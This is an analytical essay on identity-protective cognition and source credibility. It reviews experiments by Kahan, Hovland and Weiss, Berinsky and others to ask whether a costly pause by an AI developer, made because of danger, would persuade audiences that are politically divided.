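# Identity-protective cognition as a limit on source credibility, and what it implies for a pause by an AI developer

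## What does it mean to protect an identity when judging a source?

Identity-protective cognition is people's tendency to judge evidence in ways that keep their beliefs in line with those of a group they belong to and value. Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, and several colleagues developed the idea in the 2000s to explain why Americans split along group lines over questions of fact, such as whether guns make people safer or whether human activity warms the climate. It matters for persuasion because people learn most of what they know about such questions from others and have to decide whom to believe.

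A warning usually persuades more when the speaker had reason not to give it. That advantage might shrink or vanish if accepting the warning would set the listener against their own group. If an AI company halts work on its most capable systems and cites danger as the reason, it loses money and its lead over competitors, so its warning ought to be persuasive. But the warning may be much less persuasive to people who associate the company, or worry about AI in general, with the other political side.

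### Credibility, and why it helps to speak against one's interest

Source credibility means how expert and how trustworthy an audience takes a speaker to be. A source can easily have one quality without the other. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) asked people to value hypothetical used cars based on what sources told them. The sources differed in mechanical knowledge and were friends of the buyer, friends of the seller, or neutral. A skilled mechanic who is the seller's friend, for example, knows what the car is worth but has a reason not to tell the buyer.

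In a classic experiment, *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale history students articles on four disputed questions of the day, attributing the same text to different sources. An article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students had rated trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% had. Across the four topics, opinion moved toward the article's position in a net 23.0% of cases under a trusted name and 6.6% under a distrusted one. Students learned the facts about equally well either way, so the name changed only what they accepted. The main comparison rests on only 61 students, and on one topic (whether television would close cinemas) a distrusted gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine.

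A less famous result from the same experiment matters more here. Students who already agreed with an article were more likely to call its author fair. When articles were attributed to the trusted names, 78.3% of students who agreed beforehand called the author fair, compared with 57.9% of those who disagreed or had no view. So the students judged an author's credibility partly by what the author concluded.

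Listeners also consider why a speaker is making a claim. When a tobacco company vouches for cigarettes, its profits are enough to explain the statement, whether or not cigarettes are safe. When a speaker argues against their own interest, self-interest can't explain the claim, so the most likely explanation is that the speaker believes it. Rozenberg Quarterly's textbook chapter *being human chapter 8 persuasion* gives the standard example, a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster and colleagues in which a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive.

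A costly signal applies the same logic to actions. It is an act that reveals what the actor believes or intends, because someone who believed or intended otherwise would lose too much by doing it. A company can announce that its product is dangerous and lose little, and the announcement may even advertise how powerful the product is. Stopping work for months while competitors continue is much harder to fake, but it is still evidence only of sincerity. A sincere company can be wrong about the risk, so a listener who doubts its judgment has no reason to be persuaded by how much it gave up.

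### How much should a warning move a listener?

The usual yardstick is Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief in light of evidence. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, sets it out in one line:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

The prior odds express how likely the listener thought the claim was before hearing the evidence, and the posterior odds express how likely the listener should think it is afterward. The likelihood ratio measures the weight of the evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the ratio is 1, the odds should stay the same.

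Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that some risk from AI is serious. The table shows three cases for this listener. All the numbers are illustrative.

| What the developer does | Chance of it if the risk is serious | Chance of it if not | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues a cheap warning | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 25% |
| Makes a costly pause | 40% | 5% | 8 | about 67% |
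| Makes the same pause, which the listener thinks also serves publicity | 40% | 30% | 1.33 | 25% |

For the costly pause, dividing 40 by 5 gives a ratio of 8, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, a probability of two-thirds. A pause is less likely than a warning whether or not the risk is serious, but it is strong evidence because a developer would hardly ever pause if nothing were wrong.

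That also makes it fragile. In the bottom row, the company has given up just as much, but the listener can think of another reason for doing so and finds the pause no more convincing than a press release.

Nothing in the bottom row is irrational, since this developer may have a history of stunts. As Kahan points out, Bayes' theorem specifies how to use a likelihood ratio but not how to arrive at one. The problem arises if the listener chose 30% because a lower number would have led to an unwelcome conclusion.

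### Motivated reasoning

Psychologists call that motivated reasoning. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed the experiments and sorted the motives into two kinds. An accuracy motive is a wish to reach the correct conclusion, while a directional motive is a wish to reach a particular one. Both work through ordinary thinking, by influencing which memories people search, which rules they apply and which arguments they check.

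Researchers studied the motive to be accurate mostly by raising the stakes of being wrong. In one experiment, the psychologist Philip Tetlock told some people that they would have to justify their verdicts in a simulated murder trial, and they relied less on whatever evidence they had seen first. The instruction had no such effect on people who heard it after the evidence, which suggests that the motive changes how people take in information and not just how carefully they word an answer. Trying to be accurate doesn't always help, though. Kunda also describes an experiment in which people who expected to justify themselves gave more weight to irrelevant details because they were thinking harder about everything.

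Directional motives have a limit that matters a good deal for costly signals. On Kunda's account, people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. Someone who hopes to do well at university, for example, recalls past successes more readily than past failures and doesn't notice the selection. But people often accept conclusions they dislike when the argument is strong enough.

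If that is right, a costly act should be harder to dismiss when people have fewer respectable excuses for dismissing it. "They are doing it for the publicity" is a respectable excuse for dismissing a short pause that costs little, but it becomes less respectable as the losses grow.

Kunda was answering an objection from the 1970s, when critics showed that every experiment then offered as proof of motivated reasoning could be explained without motives. People might have drawn the flattering conclusion because their existing beliefs made it seem more plausible. The same objection can be raised against identity-protective cognition, since people may simply distrust certain sources.

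### Identity as the motive

Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning toward conclusions that keep a person in agreement with their group. The term comes from an attempt to explain why, in surveys, white men report less fear than women and minorities of many hazards, from pollution to handguns. Researchers call this the white-male effect. Education doesn't explain the gap, which remains after controlling for schooling, and men and women differ even among scientists who assess risks for a living. The idea that women worry more because they care for others doesn't explain it either, since African-American men worry about as much as women do.

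Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007), in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, proposed that the effect came from a particular subset of white men. They measured each person's cultural worldview as a position on two survey scales. One runs from hierarchy to equality, with statements such as "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country." The other runs from individualism to community and includes items on how far people should look after themselves. The scheme comes from the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that people pick out dangers according to the kind of society they favor.

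*Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2005), an earlier draft of the study, drew on telephone interviews with 1,844 American adults in the summer of 2004. On a scale of concern about environmental risk, white men averaged 2.83, white women 3.13, and black women and men about 3.3. White men who were both hierarchical and individualist averaged 2.61, while white men who were egalitarian and communitarian averaged 3.23, not significantly different from women or black men of the same outlook. In *Key Insight*, a later Cultural Cognition Project blog post, Kahan puts the hierarchical and individualist white men at less than a sixth of the population. The white-male effect disappears when their extreme skepticism is taken into account.

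The proposed reason is that these men had the most to lose. In their circles, a man earns standing through authority in business and industry, or as a protector who owns a gun. Calling industry or guns dangerous invites regulation of those activities and resentment of the people who take part in them. Kahan and colleagues argued that women, African Americans and egalitarian white men also face threats to their identities, with their own patterns of fear and skepticism.

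The survey is good evidence that worldview is correlated with perceived risk, but weaker evidence about why. The draft explained much the same pattern by "cultural status anxiety", which the published version replaced with identity protection. This suggests that a survey taken at one moment leaves a lot of room for different psychological explanations. The worldview scales also added only moderately to what demographics and politics already predicted. In the draft, the statistical model explained 21% of the variation in environmental concern without the scales and 27% with them.

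Experiments give more direct evidence of the mechanism, particularly those that separate identity from ordinary confirmation bias, the habit of crediting whatever fits one's existing beliefs. The two are usually hard to distinguish because a person's group has also shaped those beliefs. In an experiment Kahan describes, he and his colleagues gave people evidence of global warming after they had read about geoengineering, a technological fix that might make limits on emissions unnecessary. People with pro-market leanings, whose outlook disposed them to doubt climate change, then rated the evidence as much stronger. People with anti-market leanings rated it as weaker than did others of the same outlook who had read about the need for stricter emission limits. The reading about geoengineering changed what accepting the evidence would seem to imply for each side, but it had no bearing on whether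 the planet is warming. If confirmation bias alone explained the ratings, the reading should not have affected them.

### Why it might be rational

Kahan claims that a person who reasons this way may be perfectly rational. An ordinary citizen's beliefs about climate change have no meaningful effect on the climate or on climate policy, but they can have a large effect on the citizen's own life. A rancher whose friends and customers all regard global warming as a hoax may lose the friends and some of the customers if he comes to believe it is real, so the accurate belief can leave him worse off.

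One might reply that the rancher could change his mind and keep quiet, since friends punish only the dissent they hear. Kahan's answer is that such beliefs serve to reliably produce the feelings that convey allegiance, so someone who sincerely shares the group's view doesn't have to pretend. This is plausible, but it describes an incentive without showing how many people respond to it. Kahan wrote in 2016 that researchers were still debating whether politically motivated reasoning is the best explanation of disagreement over facts.

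The argument is clearest where a position has become a widely recognized sign of group membership. But people can also divide over a risk on which no group has yet taken a position. Kahan cites experiments on unfamiliar issues such as nanotechnology, where people had no earlier position to defend and those who received information still split along political lines. He suggests that they react to the new risk as their group reacts to technological risks generally. The argument more strictly requires that the believer's own choices don't depend on being right. A false belief about rainfall has consequences for a county engineer planning flood defenses that it doesn't have for the rancher. Even where that condition holds, what suits each person can be bad for everyone, since a public that reasons this way will be slow to agree on a real danger.

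In *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, Kahan argues that on issues tied to group identity, the people best at avoiding scientific misconceptions are also the most polarized, which suggests that the tendency is not a sign of low intelligence. This fits Kunda's view of reasoning as building a case. The tendency can also be reduced. In the experiment in *Countering identity-protective responses to climate change data*, people studied a single graph of yearly global temperatures, in some versions with remarks by a NASA spokesperson or by President Obama. Both liberals and conservatives gave identity-protective responses, and both gave fewer of them when they examined the graph closely in a setting that called for accuracy.

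### Four ways to resist a warning

"They rejected it because of who they are" can describe at least four different reactions, and writers on the subject often run them together.

The most familiar way to protect an identity is to doubt the speaker. The listener decides that an AI developer's engineers don't understand the risk or that its executives are lying about it. This doubt may come from the speaker's record or from the conclusion, as when people rate the same scientist as more or less of an expert depending on which side he takes.

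A listener can also discount a message while still believing that the speaker is honest and knows her field. Hovland and Weiss partly separated these judgments by asking whether an author had been fair and, in another question, whether the facts justified his conclusion. Among students who did not already agree with the article, 51.9% called the distrusted authors fair, but only 36.7% thought the conclusion justified.

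Another response is expulsion, in which listeners stop counting the speaker as a member of the group. Some Republican voters may decide that a Republican senator who endorses a carbon tax is not really a Republican. Expulsion removes the discomfort because listeners no longer have to explain why one of their own disagrees.

Backlash is the strongest reaction and should be defined most strictly, as a shift in opinion away from the position the message argues for. An unchanged opinion does not count. In the earlier example, backlash requires a likelihood ratio below 1. If the listener thought a pause was twice as likely when the risk was not serious as when it was, a 20% belief that the risk was serious would fall to about 11%.

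A survey that measures only whether people believe the warning cannot distinguish doubt, discounting and expulsion, since all three can leave beliefs unchanged. But they need different remedies. More proof of honesty might persuade a listener who suspects a lie, but it won't persuade one who never doubted the speaker's honesty.

### The dissenter and the outsider who pays

Two kinds of speaker get credit for surprising an audience, and it is easy to treat evidence about one as evidence about the other.

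An in-group dissenter, such as the senator with the carbon tax, shares the audience's group identity but takes the position associated with the other side. An out-group source is a speaker whom the audience places in a rival group, and such a source may sacrifice something to make a point. A developer that pauses at its own expense is an out-group source of this kind to a listener who regards AI companies as allies of the opposing party.

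The audience already trusts the dissenter's values. The dissenter's view is surprising because it breaks with the group, so listeners can't use the most convenient dismissal, that people like that always say such things. The dissenter may also make the view safer to hold, by showing conservative listeners, for example, that they can agree and still be conservatives.

The self-sacrificing outsider starts without that trust, and the sacrifice rules out a different motive, financial gain. The speaker may still be making the sacrifice to advance a cause the listener opposes. People do make sacrifices for their causes, so a listener who sees the pause as a move on behalf of the other party may not find the sacrifice surprising. The sacrifice also doesn't protect a listener who agrees with the outsider, because that still means agreeing with the other side. However, only the dissenter risks expulsion.

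Much of the encouraging evidence concerns speakers who take unexpected positions without giving up money or halting work. In *Cultural Cognition and Risk Communication*, for instance, Kahan, Braman and colleagues found that a gap between cultural groups over the safety of a vaccine nearly closed when advocates argued for the side people would not expect from their apparent values. Whether a rival's sacrifice can have the same effect as a friend's dissent is a separate question. Answering it requires experiments in which the speaker stays an outsider and only the size of the sacrifice changes.

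## Do people decide who is an expert by what the expert concludes?

People largely do judge who is an expert by what the expert concludes, at least when the risk is politically disputed and the conclusion is the best clue to which side the expert is on. The main evidence comes from two experiments by Dan Kahan and his colleagues, whose results seem at first to conflict over how much the speaker matters when the conclusion is unwelcome. In one, an outstanding academic record did little to convince people that a scientist was an expert if they disliked the scientist's conclusion. In the other, people gave an unwelcome argument more weight when it came from someone who seemed to share their values.

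### One professor, two conclusions

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, asked about 1,500 American adults to imagine advising a friend who had found a book about a disputed risk and wondered whether its author knew the subject. Participants saw the author's photograph, a short résumé and an excerpt from the book. The three books, by fictional authors, covered climate change, nuclear waste disposal, and laws that let people carry concealed handguns. Each author had a doctorate from one elite university, a professorship at another and membership in the National Academy of Sciences.

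Only the excerpt varied. Some participants read one in which the author called the risk high, and others read one in which the same man called it low. The climate author, for example, wrote either that human activity was clearly warming the planet or that it was too early to say so. Participants then rated how far they agreed that he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

When the climate author called the risk high, 88% of egalitarian communitarians (people on the equality and community side of the two worldview scales) agreed that he was an expert, but only 23% of hierarchical individualists, who are on the opposite side of both scales, did. When he called the evidence inconclusive, hierarchical individualists were more likely than egalitarian communitarians to accept him as an expert. Readers were also more likely to accept the nuclear waste and handgun authors as experts when the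 author's conclusion fit their worldview.

The result is more striking than ordinary disagreement because the question was about expertise, and participants could have rejected the author's conclusion and still called him an expert. Many didn't, though some of them may have judged him incompetent because they thought his conclusion was false, which needs no identity motive.

Kahan and his co-authors used this to explain why people disagree about what most scientists think. Someone who counts a scientist as an expert only when the scientist agrees with them will overestimate how many experts share their view. No cultural group was consistently right about where the experts stood, judging by the National Academy's reports on the three topics.

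Suppose 90 of 100 scientists say a risk is serious and 10 say it isn't. A skeptic who accepts all 10 dissenters as experts but only a third of the others will count 40 experts, 30 of whom (75%) consider the risk serious. The skeptic underestimates the agreement but still sees a clear majority. To believe that scientists are evenly split, the skeptic would have to reject even more of the 90 or hear from an unrepresentative set of scientists to begin with.

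### Arguments from people with visible values

The other experiment gave the speakers recognizable values. Kahan, Braman and colleagues tested 1,538 adults in *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (2008; published in a journal in 2010). The experiment concerned a proposal to vaccinate all American girls against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. The proposal was already politically contentious by 2007. The researchers expected hierarchical people to see more risk because the program seemed to condone sex outside traditional norms, and individualists to see more risk because it interfered with personal choice.

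Participants answered seven questions about the vaccine's risks and benefits, which the researchers combined into a four-point scale. A control group of 254 people answered without reading any arguments. Another 252 first read opposing arguments from two unnamed policy experts. The expert in favor argued that the vaccine protected against the types of HPV that cause 70% of HPV-related cancers. The critic argued that it did nothing to prevent the other 30% and might encourage unprotected sex.

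The remaining 1,032 people read the same arguments under the photographs of two supposed professors, each with a list of his books. The titles made each professor's values obvious. The hierarchical individualist had written *The War on American Manhood* and *Why Big Government Doesn't Work*, and his egalitarian communitarian counterpart had written *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia* and *People Before Profit!* Two more advocates held the other combinations of values. The researchers had refined all four by asking separate groups to guess how each man would answer the worldview questions. All four were white men, so that race and gender would not affect the comparison.

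Any of the four could make either argument, which made 12 pairings. The table shows the estimated risk perceptions of typical members of the two groups that Kahan and colleagues expected to differ most.

| What participants read first | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Both arguments, from unnamed experts | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
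| Both arguments, each from the expected advocate | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Both arguments, each from the unexpected advocate | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |
| Both arguments, from advocates equally close to the reader's values or equally far from them | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |

Without arguments, the two groups differed only a little in perceived risk. Reading arguments from both sides raised perceived risk by 0.71 points among hierarchical individualists and by 0.30 among egalitarian communitarians, so the gap more than tripled. Kahan and colleagues attribute this to biased assimilation, which is confirmation bias in how people read a balanced set of arguments.

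The gap was widest when the hierarchical individualist attacked the vaccine and the egalitarian communitarian defended it. When they swapped sides, the gap fell to 0.16 and was no longer statistically significant. In mixed pairings, where neither advocate was closer to the reader's values, it was 0.50. The gap between the other two cultural groups, hierarchical communitarians and egalitarian individualists, was 0.62 with the expected advocates and almost zero with the unexpected ones.

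### How much the vaccine experiment can bear

These figures are less direct than they look. For each reader, the researchers calculated a "cultural affinity" score, the distance between the reader's worldview and that of the vaccine's defender, minus the distance between the reader's worldview and that of its critic. They then fitted one equation to everyone who had seen the advocates:

perceived risk = 1.43 + 0.42 × hierarchy + 0.14 × individualism + 0.19 × affinity

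A reader whose values are closer to the critic's has a higher affinity score and, on average, sees more risk. The last three rows of the table come from putting the highest, lowest and middle affinity scores into this equation. The 1,032 people were spread over 12 pairings, so only about 86 saw any given pair of advocates. Roughly a quarter of the sample were hierarchical individualists, so perhaps 20 of them saw the exact pairing that matters most here. The statistical evidence that affinity matters comes from the whole sample and is respectable, but the finding that the gap nearly disappears is an extrapolation to the ends of the scale.

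The equation also assumes that affinity moves every group by the same amount, so the experiment can't show whether hierarchical individualists respond to a surprising ally more or less than egalitarians do. A bigger problem is that the swap has a hierarchical individualist hear both a like-minded professor defend the vaccine and a man he probably dislikes attack it. The gap might close because the ally is persuasive, because the opponent discredits the argument he makes, or both, and the difference matters to anyone hoping to win over a hostile audience.

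Comparisons between the first two rows and the last three also need some caution. The researchers ran the versions without advocates in April 2007 and the version with advocates in August, so they did not randomly assign people to a version with or without advocates.

A narrower gap also doesn't mean the public is better informed. With the unexpected advocates, both groups rated the vaccine's risk at about 2.85, well above either group's rating before reading anything, even though public health officials were recommending the vaccine. Swapping the advocates reassured hierarchical individualists and alarmed egalitarian communitarians by equal amounts.

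Kahan and colleagues advised against recruiting surprising advocates, because people who suspect manipulation will take the recruitment as proof that the case is weak. They cited Rick Perry, the conservative governor of Texas, whose vaccination order was defeated after news emerged that the vaccine's manufacturer had donated to his campaign. They preferred debates with people of varied values on both sides, which is roughly what the mixed pairings represent.

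### Why credentials failed where shared values helped

In both experiments, the speakers had academic standing and some took positions that part of the audience disliked. The experiments differed in what the audience knew about the speakers' values. The climate author's résumé gave no hint of his politics, but his conclusion gave a strong one in the United States. A hierarchical individualist who read that humans were warming the planet could easily guess that the author was a liberal professor. The vaccine advocates' books had already shown their values, so the audience didn't have to infer them from the positions they took.

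On this reading, people first ask whether a speaker is one of their own, and they judge that by the speaker's conclusion only when they have nothing better to go on. That would reconcile the results. It would also be a problem for an AI developer whose politics are unclear to the public. If the developer's warning sounds like something the other party would say, some listeners may conclude from the warning itself that the developer belongs to that party.

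The explanation is still a guess, because the experiments differ in other ways. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman asked whether one man was an expert. The vaccine researchers asked how dangerous the vaccine was, but not whether the advocates seemed honest or knowledgeable. They acknowledge that their results don't show how or why shared values make a speaker more credible. The vaccine was also a much newer issue than climate change, and the groups differed little about it before they read anything. Someone who shares a group's values may find it easier to change minds before a position has become a sign of membership in the group. A cleaner test would use one issue, vary the author's values and his conclusion separately, and ask about both his expertise and the risk.

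Hicks and Lobato came close to such a test when they repeated an earlier experiment on scientists who disclose their values. They found no sign that people trusted a scientist more for sharing their values, but they did find evidence that his conclusion about whether a chemical causes harm may affect how trustworthy he seems. That supports the 2011 result and is hard to reconcile with the vaccine result. The conflict may be small, though, because a stated concern for public health is a much weaker sign of a person's politics than a book called *The War on American Manhood*.

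### What do the worldview scales measure?

Both experiments sort people by cultural worldview rather than by party. Critics have asked whether worldview explains anything that party and ideology don't, and the vaccine paper's analysis can't settle the question. Kahan and colleagues collected data on ideology but left it out of the analysis, because random assignment made it unnecessary to test the advocates' effect and because earlier studies had found that worldview predicted perceived risk better. Random assignment supports the finding that the choice of advocate matters, but it doesn't show that worldview rather than ideology determines which advocate appeals to whom.

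Some of the questions are also close to the opinions they are supposed to explain. The hierarchy scale includes a statement blaming social problems on the decline of the family in which "the man works and the woman stays home". Someone who agrees with it will probably be uneasy about vaccinating girls against a sexually transmitted virus. These two views about sex and family would be correlated whether or not people were protecting an identity.

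Kahan replies that the scales were never meant to capture a separate cause. On the Cultural Cognition Project blog, he calls them "nothing more than latent-variable indicators", meaning that the answers help to locate an underlying disposition that nobody can observe directly. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, he lists this way of measuring worldviews among the features that distinguish his approach from other tests of the theory. If he is right, party and ideology may be further indicators of much the same disposition, and the choice among them is mostly practical. That helps anyone studying AI, because pollsters ask about party far more often than about hierarchy, but it also weakens the claim that culture explains something politics does not.

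The scales have worked less well outside the United States. Bašnáková, Valuš and Masaryk (2023), in *How Risky is Helping Refugees?*, gave the full set of 30 questions to 1,004 Slovak adults in November 2015, during Europe's refugee crisis. The answers formed three clusters (state intervention, traditional values and solidarity) instead of two dimensions. People who combined traditional values with support for a strong state, a combination the American labels don't capture well, tended to see refugees as a danger.

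In the Slovak study, Bašnáková and colleagues also repeated the part of the vaccine experiment in which people read balanced arguments with no named source, but they did not test advocates. The arguments had no effect. Average perceived risk on a six-point scale was 4.88 for refugees and 2.67 for the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, whether or not people read the arguments. Opinion about refugees was already so negative that it had little room to harden, but that doesn't explain the vaccine result. The tripling of the gap in the American experiment may depend on the issue, the country or the particular arguments.

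Persson, Sahlin and Wallin (2015) raise a more philosophical objection in *Climate change, values, and the cultural cognition thesis*. They argue that Kahan assumes beliefs follow from values, when values follow from beliefs just as often. In their example, a Norwegian may value outdoor life partly because they believe that time in the wilderness is healthy and makes people care for nature, and evidence against those beliefs could weaken the value. They add that values don't always push in one direction. A keen skier has a reason to dismiss global warming, to enjoy this winter's holiday, but also a reason to take it seriously, so that the children can ski too.

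The objection doesn't invalidate the vaccine experiment, because the researchers measured worldviews beforehand and a page of arguments could not have altered them. But it does affect what a worldview score means, since a person may be an egalitarian partly because of what they already believe about industry and pollution. Their "cultural" reaction to new evidence would then come partly from those earlier beliefs.

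### Does telling people that scientists agree drive them apart?

The psychologist Sander van der Linden and his colleagues challenged the 2011 paper by disputing a prediction they drew from it. If people credit only the experts they find congenial, news that scientists agree should push opposing groups further apart. In *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, 2017), they reviewed experiments in which people were told of the scientific consensus on climate change and found little sign of this. One American sample showed a negative effect among the most extreme supporters of free markets, but the effect did not reappear in a larger sample.

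Their own theory is that perceived consensus works as a gateway. People who learn that scientists agree become more convinced that climate change is real, human-caused and worrying, and then more willing to support action. In their first experiment, with 1,104 people, a short message about the consensus raised estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 percentage points.

Kahan reanalyzed the data and confirmed that increase. But he found no significant difference in personal beliefs about the climate or support for action between those who had read the message and those who had not. Van der Linden and colleagues replied that he should have compared how much each person's answers changed, rather than only the final answers. They also pointed out that the control group had just 115 members, which made real differences hard to detect.

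They had already run a larger version to fix that problem, with 6,301 people divided evenly. They posted it in March 2016, before Kahan published his criticism. Estimates of scientific agreement rose by 16.8 points among those who read the message and by 0.6 among those who did not. Belief that humans cause global warming rose by 0.27 on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.07 in the control group. Kahan objected that this sample was too large, presumably because even trivial effects become statistically significant in a big enough sample.

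The larger experiment establishes that the message moves people's own beliefs toward the science on average, but Kahan has a point about the size of the effect. The message shifted perceived agreement among scientists by 0.88 standard deviations, but belief in human-caused climate change by only 0.23.

These results don't contradict the experiment with the fictional authors, in which people had to decide whether one particular man counted as an expert. A consensus message states how many experts agree, so it gives people no individual to disqualify. But the results are strong evidence against the broader idea that people reject whatever expert opinion they dislike.

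In *Culture versus cognition is a false dilemma* (van der Linden, Maibach and Cook, 2017), van der Linden and seven co-authors argued more generally that group loyalty and ordinary mental shortcuts both shape beliefs about the climate, and that an expert consensus conveys social as well as factual information. Kahan and Carpenter answered that the National Academy of Sciences had rejected the "deficit model", which blames political conflict over science on public ignorance of the findings. Their reply is a fair warning against expecting too much from a statistic, but it is a weaker answer to critics who had just written that several explanations are probably true at once.

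### Newer tests of expertise and trust

*Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise* (2026) reports the closest recent test, an experiment in which 1,776 people read about a researcher who had written a best-selling book on abortion. The researcher had either a medical degree and long experience in the field or a mechanical engineering degree and less experience. Some participants learned that the researcher was pro-life or pro-choice, and others learned nothing about the researcher's views.

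People trusted the qualified researcher more, but shared views increased trust by over twice as much as qualifications did. In two earlier experiments in the same series, which gave no information about the expert's opinions, people relied on training and experience. So credentials count, but they count for less once people know which side the expert is on, much as in the 2011 experiment. However, abortion is far from a technical question, and someone's stance on it reveals their values and their conclusion together, so the experiment can't separate the two.

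Researchers have also studied trust in scientists before they have concluded anything. Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens (2025), in *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA*, surveyed 7,800 Americans and found that liberals trusted scientists more than conservatives did, with a gap that varied by scientific occupation. They also tried five ways of raising conservatives' trust. According to CIDRAP's *US political conservatives have deep, unbudging suspicion of science, survey suggests*, some presented findings that fit conservative beliefs and others presented conservative scientists. Rutjens says in the University of Amsterdam's *Conservative Americans consistently distrust science* (2025) that such short interventions do not work and that stronger ones are needed.

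The 2025 result is discouraging for the idea that a like-minded messenger can close the gap, but it comes from a different kind of test. The 2025 interventions tried to improve the standing of scientists in general, whereas the vaccine advocates made a specific argument about a specific risk. A conservative who warms to one conservative biologist has no particular reason to think better of other scientists.

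Altenmüller (2024), in *Explaining polarized trust in scientists*, proposes that people trust scientists more when they think scientists share their politics. Conservatives would then distrust scientists because they think scientists are liberal, and liberals would trust them for the same reason. Druckman, Ognyanova and colleagues (2025), in *Representation in science and trust in scientists in the USA*, report that women, Black people, rural residents and religious people have trusted scientists less than their counterparts for 50 years. Shared politics can't explain all of these gaps, because women and Black Americans lean Democratic. These groups are also less common among scientists, which suggests that people look for scientists who resemble them, in politics or in other ways.

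### Speakers with nothing to lose

Kahan's speakers were fictional, so their past conduct could not affect the ratings. A real company that has broken promises gives people reasons for distrust that have nothing to do with identity, while one that has kept its promises may have built up goodwill across party lines. Kahan and colleagues listed familiar bodies, such as the Food and Drug Administration, as a subject for later research. Real speakers also rarely make their values as obvious as Kahan's did with their polemical books.

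The speakers also gave up nothing, and a professor who publishes an alarming book may even profit from it. Participants might have guessed that the author of *The War on American Manhood* would lose admirers by defending the vaccine, but nobody told them so.

People may not always look for a speaker's interests. In a 2025 experiment on disagreements between scientists, *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, a vested interest made no significant difference overall to how much participants trusted the scientist making a claim. It did interact with the expertise of whoever disagreed, so participants did not ignore it entirely. Still, if an audience can overlook a speaker's reason to mislead, it could just as easily fail to notice when a speaker has no such reason.

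Visible commitment can even count against a speaker. In experiments reported in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (2026), activism made environmental scientists less credible. The loss was smaller among participants who behaved in more environmentally friendly ways and among those who trusted science more. Activism takes time and effort, so it is good evidence that a scientist means what he says, but people who didn't share the commitment seem to have taken it mainly as evidence of whose cause he was serving.

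## What happens when a member of the group breaks ranks?

A member who breaks ranks usually persuades some of their own side, at least briefly, but may also lose standing in the group. Most of the evidence of persuasion comes from experiments in which people answer questions minutes after reading a message. The evidence of lost standing comes largely from studies of reputation, which reflect months or years of argument about the dissenter. In the HPV vaccine experiment, fictional professors narrowed a cultural gap by taking unexpected sides, but nobody had the chance to disown them, whereas colleagues, leaders and voters can disown a real politician.

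### A Republican senator on "death panels"

President Obama's 2009 health care plan included payments to doctors for voluntary conversations about end-of-life care. That summer, a rumor spread that the plan would let officials decide which elderly and disabled patients deserved treatment. Sarah Palin, the 2008 Republican candidate for vice president, called these officials a "death panel". A year later, a third of Americans still believed the rumor.

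Berinsky (2015), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, tested ways of correcting the rumor that the new US health care law required elderly patients to meet officials to discuss options including euthanasia. The study involved 1,701 American adults in May 2010. A control group read nothing. The others read a news story containing the rumor, either alone, with a correction from nonpartisan groups such as the American Medical Association, or with that correction and a politician's comment. The politician was either the Republican senator Johnny Isakson, who called the rumor "nuts", or the Democratic congressman Earl Blumenauer, who called it "a blatant lie". Berinsky then asked participants whether the law contained this requirement.

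The table shows the percentage who rejected the rumor outright. The figures by party come from *Appendices for Rumors and Health Care Reform*.

| What participants read | Everyone | Attentive participants | Attentive Republicans | Attentive Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 57% | 50% | 68% |
| Rumor alone | 45% | 46% | 25% | 67% |
| Rumor and nonpartisan correction | 57% | 60% | 39% | 68% |
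| The same, plus the Republican | 58% | 69% | 61% | 85% |
| The same, plus the Democrat | 54% | 60% | 49% | 78% |

In the full sample, the three corrections worked about equally well. The Republican's correction did better only among the 55% of participants who passed two attention checks. Berinsky has a good reason to focus on this group, since someone who skims the story may not notice who is speaking at the end. But many people also skim the news, so the full-sample results may be closer to what a real correction achieves.

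Among attentive Republicans, 61% rejected the rumor after reading Isakson's comment and 49% after reading Blumenauer's. This is the experiment's clearest sign that an in-group dissenter has an advantage, but it rests on 334 people divided among five groups. On a similar question that used the phrase "death panels", 44% rejected the rumor after reading either comment. The wording of the comments probably doesn't explain the difference on the first question, because when Berinsky later swapped the quotations between speakers in a separate study of 1,354 people, participants judged the quotations equally strong.

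The Democrats' answers are more surprising, because Isakson was an out-group source for them and still did at least as well as a member of their own party. On the "death panels" question, 86% of attentive Democrats rejected the rumor after his comment and 67% after Blumenauer's. If people simply followed their own side, Blumenauer should have done better.

That looks like the usual advantage of speaking against one's interest, and it crossed party lines. But Isakson was telling Democrats something they were glad to hear, so the result doesn't show that a rival can persuade people of an unwelcome conclusion. The story also mentioned that he had co-sponsored a similar proposal in the previous Congress, so he had some stake in the matter.

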